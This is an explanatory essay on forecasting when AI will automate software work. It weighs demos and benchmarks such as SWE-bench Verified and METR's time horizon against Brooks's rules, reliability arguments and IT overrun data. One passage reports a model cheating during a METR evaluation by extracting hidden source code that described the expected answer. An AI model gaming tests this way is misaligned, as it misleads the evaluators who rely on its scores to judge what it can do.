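# Forecasting AI automation of software work when demos overstate the finished product

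## From a working demo to software in use

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will automate software work rest largely on the programs AI systems have built and their scores on standard sets of programming problems. Both come from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat these steps until they judge the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. When a person describes a program in ordinary language, an agent can often have a first version running the same day.

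That first version is usually a demo, a program that works on inputs its builder chose but has not yet been exposed to real users, real data or later changes. A finished product is software that people have reviewed, released and used, and that someone maintains. The last-mile gap is the work needed to get from a demo, or a good benchmark score, to a finished product. A forecaster who predicts a date for automation from demos and scores is assuming a size for that gap, often without stating it.

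### One small feature, start to finish

Suppose a small firm uses a program to send invoices, and it asks the program's maker for a button that downloads the year's invoices as a spreadsheet for its accountant.

On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, this request becomes an issue, an entry in which developers describe a task and discuss what it requires. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the usual route from an issue to a release. When the issue is written, only the customer can tell whether it describes the right thing, and customers often find out late. The accountant may turn out to want quarterly tax totals rather than a list of invoices.

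The next step is design, where someone has to decide which columns the file has, whether it includes cancelled invoices, how it handles invoices in a foreign currency, and which employees may download it. People who know the customer's business have to judge these choices, because nobody has yet written down right answers for a computer to check them against.

The programmer or agent then writes the code on a branch, a separate version of the codebase where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and saves it in commits, which are small, reversible changes, each with a short description. Many demos stop at this point, when whoever wrote the code can see at once whether it runs, for example whether the button appears, the file downloads or the spreadsheet opens.

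Tests are small programs that run the new code on set inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. They can run in seconds, but they check only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose the code handles a file that uses commas to separate columns, but makes no allowance for commas inside a name. If no test includes a client called "Harris, Cole & Sons", every test will pass, but in the real file that name will split across two columns and push the amounts into the wrong place.

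The developer now opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before it joins the main codebase. Because these colleagues know the code, they may catch problems that don't show on the screen while the button works. They may notice the comma, see that the new code duplicates an existing export routine, or find that a user can download another firm's invoices by editing the web address.

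Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the main codebase. The decision is usually made by a maintainer, who is responsible for the whole codebase and can tell whether the feature belongs in it and fits with other recent changes.

After the merge, the team releases a numbered version of the software to users. The people who run the release have to know that the update installs on customers' machines and leaves old data intact. The chain that Demirer and colleagues describe ends with the release, but customers then start using the feature. When a firm with 60,000 invoices uses it, the server runs out of memory, and the engineers on call see the crash within minutes. The misplaced amounts are harder to notice, and perhaps only an accountant will ever find them, at the end of the tax year.

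Maintenance covers all fixes, adaptations and improvements made to software after its first delivery. For example, the tax office may change its rules, or another customer may want the same export for receipts. The quality of the original code then depends on how easily someone can change it, which is best judged by a programmer who returns to the code two years later.

A machine can quickly check whether the code runs and passes its tests, but particular people have to judge most of the rest, some of them much later. This difference affects how AI improves. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers there; it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable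 Tasks* (2026) explains.

### What demos and benchmarks cover

A demo of the export button shows that at least one path through the code works. It also gives the customer something to try, which is often the fastest way to discover that the request was wrong. But it is weak evidence of how the button handles inputs the builder did not choose.

A benchmark removes the builder's choice of inputs because its problems and scoring method are fixed. The most prominent one for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from the history of 12 open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure. Each problem starts from a real issue that a project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, and edits the files without seeing the tests that will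 be used to grade it. Graders then run two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent has broken something else. The agent gets credit for a problem only if it passes every test in both sets.

One problem comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Its kernS function crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs kernS on the same expression and checks that it returns the correct algebra.

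The word "Verified" refers to a round of screening in which 93 developers examined 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three developers assigned to each problem. OpenAI discarded a problem if any one of the three found its description seriously vague or thought its tests might reject a valid solution. Those rules, with a few other grounds, removed 68% of the sample, and they would also have excluded the invoice export as the customer first described it. The screening made the benchmark fairer but less typical of software work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the benchmark's problems as bug fixes and only 9% as feature requests. The screeners judged that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the problems and more than four hours for only three of them. Fixes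 in the easiest group changed five lines of code on average. Nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django.

| Stage | Demo | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The builder picks it | A clear issue, ready-made |
| Design | As far as the screen shows | Mostly fixed by the issue and the existing code |
| Code | Yes | Yes, usually a few lines |
| Tests | The builder tries it out | Hidden tests decide the result |
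| Review and merge | No | No |
| Release and operation | No | No |
| Later change | No | No |

Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and that month OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, some problems have flaws that make models look worse than they are. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. Second, the problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI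 checked could reproduce some of them from its training, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a new parameter that the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which later version of Django had introduced it.

Even a clean pass leaves open whether a project's maintainers would have merged the change.

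### The time horizon

Benchmark percentages are hard to project forward because they cannot exceed 100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure with no such ceiling, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

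METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit that developed the measure, pays experienced professionals to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an agent several times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts that length at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

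The figure of two and a quarter hours for GPT-5 describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The agent's success rate also varies widely among tasks of about that length, rather than being close to 50% on each. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

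The comparison also depends on how well the human knows the work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start without prior context. METR therefore likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. A programmer who has worked on the same invoicing program for years may get far more done in that time. The hundred-odd tasks behind the GPT-5 figure became too short for newer models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

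### Code share, task share and labour share

A forecast that AI will "do 90% of programming" could be about any of three quantities. Code share is the fraction of new code that AI writes. Task share is the fraction of a programmer's tasks that AI can do. Labour share, as the term is used here, is the human work that it still takes to deliver software and keep it running, as a fraction of what it took before. (Economists use the same words for the part of national income that goes to workers.)

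News coverage focuses on the share of code that AI writes because companies can count it. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A widely shared post claimed instead that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents", and State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* pointed out that the figure measures code, not people. Sources also define AI-written code differently. Google's 75% covers new code that engineers have approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), while programmers surveyed by the software company Sonar put the share of code that AI had written or "significantly assisted" at 42%.

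Benchmark scores and time horizons are evidence about task share, but only for the kinds of task they include. Records of real use give a rougher picture of how people and AI divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

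Labour share can stay high even when code share reaches 100%. Suppose the invoice export takes a team 40 hours over its first year, 10 of them spent writing code, and an agent takes over all 10. The developer now spends 3 hours instructing the agent and checking its work. The reviewer spends 4 extra hours, because there is more code to read and nobody on the team wrote it. AI has written every line, but the feature still takes 37 hours of human work, a saving of 7.5%. If coding had taken 30 of the 40 hours, the team would have saved more than half its time at the same code share.

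Those hours are invented, but Chen and Stratton (2026), who followed more than 700 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that reviews did take longer after the firms adopted coding agents. The agents raised lines of code by 30%, but there was no statistically significant change in finished work or employment.

Evidence from individual companies is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing 100% of the code of leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, was still hiring, though mostly generalists. That does not prove that each feature takes as much human work as it used to, since a team may hire because it is building more. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the saving from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated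 that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as compact as the old. Some colleagues at METR dispute this conclusion, and even on that estimate, eight times the code could mean as little as twice the work done.

Forecasters who accept these numbers can still disagree about the future of the last-mile gap. Some expect it to last, with finished products trailing well behind demos. Others think better models will close it, as they have closed the gap on many benchmarks. Still others expect the gap to shift as agents take over more of the production, leaving people to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

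## The view that the gap will last, and the record of past projects

People who expect the last-mile gap to persist draw on what programmers knew long before AI could write code, which is that a working program can be far from a finished product. They argue that writing code was never most of the job, so most of the job would remain even if a machine wrote the code instantly. They also point to decades of late and over-budget projects as a sign that even professionals underestimate the work left once a first version runs. The argument about the division of work is stronger than the one about overruns, because overruns measure how far a project exceeded its estimates, not how much work remained after the first version.

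### Coding as a share of the job

In 1964 Frederick Brooks became manager of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak. It came out late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate, and did not perform very well until several releases after the first. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) tried to explain why. He began with newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage who had built an important program and outdone large teams. Every programmer was ready to believe such stories, since the usual figure for industrial teams was only 1,000 statements of code a year, yet companies had not replaced their teams with garage pairs.

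He explained that the garage pair and the industrial team make different things. The pair makes a program that its author can run on the machine where he wrote it. To turn it into what he called a programming product, someone has to generalise it to handle the range of inputs users will bring, test it at the edges of that range, and document it so that strangers can use, fix and extend it. He estimated that a product costs at least three times as much as a debugged program that does the same thing. Making a program work as a component of a larger system is a separate job. The component has to match agreed interfaces, stay within a budget of memory and computer time, and run correctly with all the other components, which also costs at least three times as much as the program alone. He put the cost of software that is both a product and part of a system at nine times that of the program. He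 multiplied the two factors because he considered them essentially independent, as he wrote in a later restatement reproduced by Ballew (2021) in a review also called *The Mythical Man-Month*.

The invoice export needed both kinds of work. Handling a comma in a client's name is generalisation, while reusing the existing export routine and preventing one firm from seeing another's invoices are system work. A demo of the button is at best equivalent to the garage program. If an agent builds that demo in an afternoon and these multiples hold, eight-ninths of the total cost remains.

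Brooks also had a rule for dividing up a schedule: a third for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter for testing the complete system. Few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their schedule on testing, but most did. Demos usually come before system testing, and many of the projects were on schedule until that testing began, so managers and customers learned of the trouble only when delivery was close.

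If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a 12-month project on this schedule would lose its two months of coding and take ten months, which is only 1.2 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the time disappears, the work goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast, a case of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that nothing else changes, when coding agents also write and run tests. If they took over the first quarter of testing as well as the coding, seven months would remain and the project would go about 1.7 times as fast. If they took over all the testing, only the four months of planning would remain and the project would go three times as fast. To do that, agents would have to find the bugs that appear when components that work separately are combined, and the bugs nobody thought to test for. Any further gain would have to come from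 faster planning.

Brooks presented both the multiples and the schedule as rules of thumb from his own experience, without a dataset behind them. They describe large systems from an era when a team might employ a clerk to log and key in its computer input. The work on a web application built from ready-made components may divide up quite differently. The multiples and the schedule fractions also can't be combined into one estimate, because the multiples compare costs and the fractions divide calendar time.

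Programmers have a joking ninety-ninety rule, which they usually credit to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. It says that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the time, and the last 10% takes the other 90%. The total is 180% because the project has run 80% over schedule. The rule is a useful warning about progress reports, because a program that looks 90% complete may have needed only half the hours it will take to finish, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

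### Difficulty that tools leave in place

Someone who doubts the schedule fractions can still accept a more general argument from Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", reprinted in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. The essay divides the difficulty of software into accidental and essential parts. Accidental difficulty comes from the means of production, such as awkward programming languages, slow machines and the labour of turning a design into code. Essential difficulty lies in creating the design, which means working out what the software should do in every case and how its parts fit together.

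Brooks traced the essential part to four properties of software. It is complex, with few repeated parts and a huge number of possible states. It has to fit institutions and other systems that people designed without it in mind, as the export button must follow tax rules. Users keep wanting it changed. It is also invisible, meaning that no single drawing shows its whole structure the way a floor plan shows a house.

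If accidental work takes half of all effort, a tool that eliminates it makes programmers twice as productive. For a tenfold gain, accidental work would have to take at least nine-tenths of the effort. Brooks thought that earlier advances, such as high-level languages, had already removed much of it, and he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

Coding agents can make design decisions, such as how to store the invoices or how to split a large file into batches, whereas a new programming language only helps a designer write decisions down. So the essay's argument for a limit on what languages and editors can contribute does not apply to agents in the same way. "Essential" meant that the difficulty belongs to the problem, and a machine may still be able to solve a difficult problem. Anyone who argues that agents will remain unable to handle the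 essential part has to name something they need and cannot get.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, tries to explain why coding agents seem incredible in personal use yet appear to change so little in most larger organisations. The programmer, who uses agents both at work and at home, attributes the difference mainly to context. People who have worked on a product for years know things that are mostly not in the code, such as how many users it has, how bad an outage would be, and which other team will object to a change. They may also know that three people have tried to change a certain module, that each attempt went badly wrong, and that everyone now works around it.

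The post gives two reasons to doubt that having the experienced employee write everything down would solve the problem. The text would run to many millions of words, and it would still omit whatever the employee doesn't realise he knows until a task calls for it. Some requirements are easy to write down and test, such as that the button must download a file. Others depend on judgements that developers used to make as they worked, such as how slow a download may be before customers mind, or whether a simpler design is worth an extra second of loading.

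An agent that lacks this knowledge has to guess. Its guesses are usually right, which is why a vague instruction so often produces a good result. An agent that stopped to confirm every assumption would be too slow and annoying to use. The programmer therefore thinks that wrong guesses come with the useful ones, and that AI companies can't simply fix them. In a large codebase, wrong guesses include isolated patches where a broader redesign would have been better. Each developer now also sends several agents to work on the same code, and each agent has little information about what the others are doing.

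Brooks described a similar problem among human workers. When every worker must coordinate with every other, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep in agreement, so four workers need six times as much coordination as two. He also observed that experienced workers have to spend time training new ones, and concluded that adding workers to a late software project makes it later. Agents are cheap to add, but someone still has to give each one the background and reconcile its work with everyone else's.

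One reader of *Why Software Automation Is Hard* replied that the argument might prove too much. If a company lost 11 of its 12 engineers, the replacements wouldn't know what anyone had decided in old meetings and would make wrong assumptions, and the one remaining engineer couldn't recite everything he knows. Still, nobody would conclude that the company could never recover. The programmer answered that such a company would be in serious trouble and might need two years to regain its competence, but agreed that the task was very hard rather than impossible, for people and for AI.

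That is a large concession, because it means the barrier would last only as long as the learning takes. The programmer guessed that a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) might hold 95% to 99% of the most important context if someone filled it well. He said he would be a little surprised to see such windows in less than two or three years.

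More memory would not speed up the events that an agent has to learn from. ezyang (2026), writing about AI systems that could keep learning on the job, pointed out that you cannot gain the experience of putting a feature into production until you have done it, however long that takes. The agent would have to talk to people and work on projects, and would often wait on the same things as a human engineer. In the invoice export example, an agent with perfect recall still could not learn of the accountant's complaint before the end of the tax year.

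Brooker (2026) uses this dependence on feedback to predict that websites will stay harder to automate than some low-level software, the reverse of what many people expect. People have to judge whether a website is easy to use, and their feedback is slow and inconsistent. Some low-level software has a fairly simple specification, which lists the commands it accepts, the things it must never do and the things it must eventually do. With tools that check the specification, an agent can try, fail and correct itself with no human involved.

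If Brooker is right, the lasting part of the gap is smaller than the share of non-coding work suggests. Testing took half of the OS/360-era schedule, and much of that is work a machine can check. Learning what people want and whether they are satisfied stays slow. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* observes that even a company that could build software 1,000 times as fast would still get feedback from its market at the old speed. This limits how fast a company can improve its product, but it does not by itself keep many programmers busy, since waiting for customers takes little labour.

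### The march of nines

Another argument for a lasting gap concerns reliability, and it applies even when an agent has all the context it needs. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's work on driverless cars from 2017 to 2022, explained it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, a second nine brings it to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. Karpathy claimed that each nine takes about the same amount of work. He called this a "march of nines" and estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

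Each nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. If customers run 100,000 invoice exports a year, a button that works 90% of the time produces 10,000 bad files, and one that works 99.999% of the time, or five nines, produces one. Under Karpathy's rule, the first nine is enough for an impressive demo but is a fifth of the work of reaching five. Software that needs three nines would take three times as much work as the demo. *The Mythical Man-Month* gives the same factor for a product, but the two estimates are unrelated.

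Reliability matters more in long tasks because small failure rates compound. If a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
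| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A job with ten times as many steps needs about one more nine of reliability per step, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, to keep the same chance of success. Brooks likewise argued that any one task in a schedule may go as planned, but a large project chains many tasks end to end, so the chance that all of them go well becomes vanishingly small.

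The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. Real projects survive because people and programs catch mistakes. Suppose each step goes wrong 1% of the time, but tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixes the ones they catch. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%, with no improvement in the agent's first attempts. So compounding is most serious for errors that no test catches, such as a misunderstood request or amounts in the wrong column. Correlated failures also change the result. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get the next 99 steps wrong for that one reason, and one correction could then fix them all.

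Patel questioned how far the lesson from cars applies to software. A driver's mistake can kill someone, and he put the human rate at about one mistake every seven years, a standard that most software never has to meet. Karpathy replied that production software has the same problem, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. He made an exception for what he calls vibe coding, where someone casually builds a low-stakes program by telling an AI what they want. Many of the programs people show as demos fall under that exception.

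Patel also argued that much of the decade spent on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which general AI models now supply from the start, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy questioned how much of this the models supply, but agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical. These points make the analogy less useful for predicting dates. The claim that each nine takes equal work is one engineer's impression from one field. Even if it is exactly right, it does not mean that each nine takes equal time, because better tools could do the same work faster.

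Karpathy has since sounded more optimistic about speed. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that the people best at working with agents gain far more than a factor of ten. Karpathy still distinguishes vibe coding from professional work, where engineers remain responsible for their software and must maintain its quality. The two positions are compatible, since agents can speed up the work of making software reliable without lowering the level of reliability that a bank or a hospital needs.

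### How far planners miss

Software's record of overruns, which people who expect the gap to last often cite, can show how badly people estimate work but not how much of it comes after the demo. An overrun compares a project's actual cost or duration with the estimate, and a competent estimate already includes testing, review and release. The invoice export took 10 hours of coding and 40 hours of work in all. If the team estimated 40 hours, it had no overrun, and if it estimated 20, the overrun was 100%. In both cases, the finished product took four times as long as the code.

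Barry Boehm drew the best-known picture of this uncertainty, a cone, in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). When a team is still asking whether a project is feasible, the final cost may be anywhere from a quarter to four times the estimate. Once the team has written detailed requirements, the range narrows to about a factor of 1.5 either way. Boehm based the original ranges on judgement rather than measurements.

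Todd Little later tested the cone on 106 software projects at one company, comparing actual with estimated duration. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports that the projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. Little also found that uncertainty about the time remaining stayed about equally wide throughout the projects, although the cone is usually read as showing that it narrows. Estimates may narrow because a team settles open questions, which it can fail to do even over months.

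Magne Jørgensen, a Norwegian researcher who has long studied software estimates, found smaller errors in the wider literature. In 2003 he and Kjetil Moløkken reviewed the available surveys and reported that 60% to 80% of projects ran over on effort or schedule, with effort typically 30% to 40% above the estimate. In their later comparison of 42 projects, included in a table compiled by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, projects that followed a fixed sequence of stages used 29% more effort than estimated on average, against 9% for projects with more flexible methods. That fits Little's finding, since flexible methods usually show customers working software early, so questions come up sooner. The sample is small, though, and a flexible project can also stay near its estimate by dropping features.

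The Standish Group, a consulting firm, reported much worse figures. Its 1994 CHAOS report classed only 16% of software projects as successes, meaning that they finished on time and on budget with all the features in their original specification. It called 53% "challenged" and 31% failures. By 2004 the success rate had risen to 29% and the failure rate had fallen to 18%.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied these definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and concluded that the resulting figures were meaningless. The definitions measure only whether a project kept to its first forecast, not whether the software was useful. They are also one-sided, since a project that comes in far below budget counts as a success however bad the forecast was. Eveleens (2009) showed the effect of this in three organisations in a talk of the same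 name.

| Projects | Forecast of | Median deviation from actual | CHAOS success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 867 | Cost | 233% | 67% |
| 140 | Cost | 12% | 59% |
| 121 | Duration | 21% | 5.8% |

The organisation with the worst forecasts got the highest score. It judged projects by whether they stayed within budget, so its managers padded their budgets. Forecasts at the organisation with 140 projects centred on the true cost, so many projects inevitably cost slightly more than forecast, and its score fell to 35% once Eveleens also counted whether projects delivered the promised functions. The organisation with 121 projects usually forecast slightly too low, so nearly all of its projects counted against it. An average across organisations like these reflects both office politics and engineering, in unknown proportions. The CHAOS figures therefore cannot show that most software projects fail,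 let alone how far a demo is from a finished product.

### Projects that run away

More careful data on costs show a typical project near its budget and a minority far above it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 information technology projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one in six projects went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. Those projects contribute about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five in six must have come in roughly 8% under budget on average.

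Public agencies ran 92% of these projects, 83% were in the United States, and the average cost was $167 million. Levi Strauss, one of the private examples in Flyvbjerg and Budzier, budgeted less than $5 million to move to a single business system and later took a $192.5 million charge against earnings. Much of that damage came from running the business on a system that wasn't ready. The company could not fill orders and closed its three US distribution centres for a week.

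The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues covers a broader sample of 5,392 projects of all sizes, completed between 2002 and 2014 for companies and US government agencies. For the 4,677 with usable cost figures, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so a typical project cost about as much as estimated. A few projects with high ratios raised the mean to 1.8. The highest ratio was for a workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

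Above a ratio of two, the data fit a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. This tail contains 495 projects, or about 11% of the full sample. The study put the figure at 26.5% of observations, and the *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this percentage refers to the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Under the fitted curve, about 41% of the projects that at least double their budget also at least quadruple it, and about 41% of those reach eight times. Under a bell curve, those shares would soon shrink to almost nothing.

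*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by several of the same researchers, compares IT with 22 other types of project and finds that IT has the fattest tail. According to Percival, only 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. But 18% of the IT projects ran over by more than half, and their average overrun was 453%. The new estimate of the tail implies that about 53% of projects that reach an extreme overrun go on to reach twice that overrun, while the earlier estimate implied 41%. With a tail that fat, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average of past projects never settles because the next disaster can always move it.

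Missing projects probably make past projects look more successful than they were. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out cancelled projects because organisations tend not to record how they ended. Only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data, and firms that track their projects well may also run them well. The costs also exclude maintenance and operation, so they cover a product only until roughly the point when it goes into use.

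Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail to connections between components. Fixing a fault in one component can force changes in the components connected to it, which can force further changes. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a power law, but real projects also get out of control because of changing goals, weak management and resistance from the people who are supposed to use the software.

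### What carries over when AI does the work

The evidence in this debate covers how much work a product takes, the errors planners make in forecasting that work, and how large the worst cases are. Each needs a separate judgement, because AI could change one without changing another.

The work Brooks listed is still needed. Software that strangers depend on has to handle unexpected inputs, work with the systems around it and come with instructions, whether a person or an AI writes the code. But his multiples no longer apply, because agents now do some of the testing, documentation and integration too. The multiples could even rise while the labour falls. Suppose a program takes 10 hours and the finished product takes 90, including those 10. If agents cut the 10 hours to 1 and the other 80 to 20, the total work falls by 77%, but the product now takes 21 times as long as the program instead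 of nine times. Demos would then be a worse guide to the finished product, even though AI had automated most of the work on it.

Planners' errors are a weaker basis for predictions. Much of the measured error depends on how an organisation sets and uses its budgets, as the CHAOS dispute showed. The median project in the largest sample had no overrun. An agent's first version may help planners by exposing a misunderstood request on the first day, or mislead them by looking finished. Data collected before coding agents existed cannot settle which effect is larger.

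Extreme cost overruns are the part of the past record most likely to continue. If they come from connections between components, writing code faster won't prevent them, and agents that add code quickly may add connections quickly too. The size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied, although programming tools changed a good deal in that time. Agents could still change this pattern if they can trace a chain of faults through a large system and repair the faults faster than they spread, which no earlier tool could do.

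Although AI is new, the record of past projects is still a starting point for forecasts. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) found in *The Uniqueness Trap* that, among more than 1,300 IT projects, those whose managers thought them one of a kind performed worse, and the managers' opinions bore no relation to how unusual the projects really were. AI that does the work itself is a bigger change than most managers could point to, so new evidence can overturn the old record. Until it does, a forecast should allow for AI delivering most ordinary projects quickly while a minority of tightly connected ones still cost several times what anyone planned.

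## The view that better models will close the gap

People who expect the last-mile gap to close see it as a list of tasks that current models do badly, and they point out that earlier lists like it shrank quickly. They can accept everything Brooks wrote about the work a product takes and still argue that models can get better at reviewing a change, finding out why a server ran out of memory and repairing an old module, just as they got better at writing code. Their main evidence is the rise in METR's time horizon, so their argument depends on what METR measures.

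### From test runs to a number of hours

METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average, get the same instructions as the agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each task also has to be hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. Debugging a complex system can count as one long task, because each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

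The agent makes six independent attempts at each task. During an attempt it can take many steps, run its code and correct itself until it finishes or reaches a limit. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating. In a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts that involved cheating. In one such attempt, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

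The curve that METR fits to the results is logistic, which means that it slopes down in an S shape from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. In symbols, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1, which means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The agent then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is one hour. METR publishes both the 50% and the 80% figures.

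### From minutes to a working week

When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripling each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new set, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, but 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Part of this acceleration came from changing the tasks, which lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's from about 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes. The old tasks had also shown an acceleration, but a weaker one, with doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024.

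The enlarged set soon became too easy as well. In January, the forecaster Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 or so. By March, that forecast already seemed much too conservative to Cotra, who had since joined METR (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about five for the older model. The estimate was very rough because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could help find its upper limit. Understanding AI cautioned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

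Kinniment and colleagues published their update, with longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

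| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
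| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

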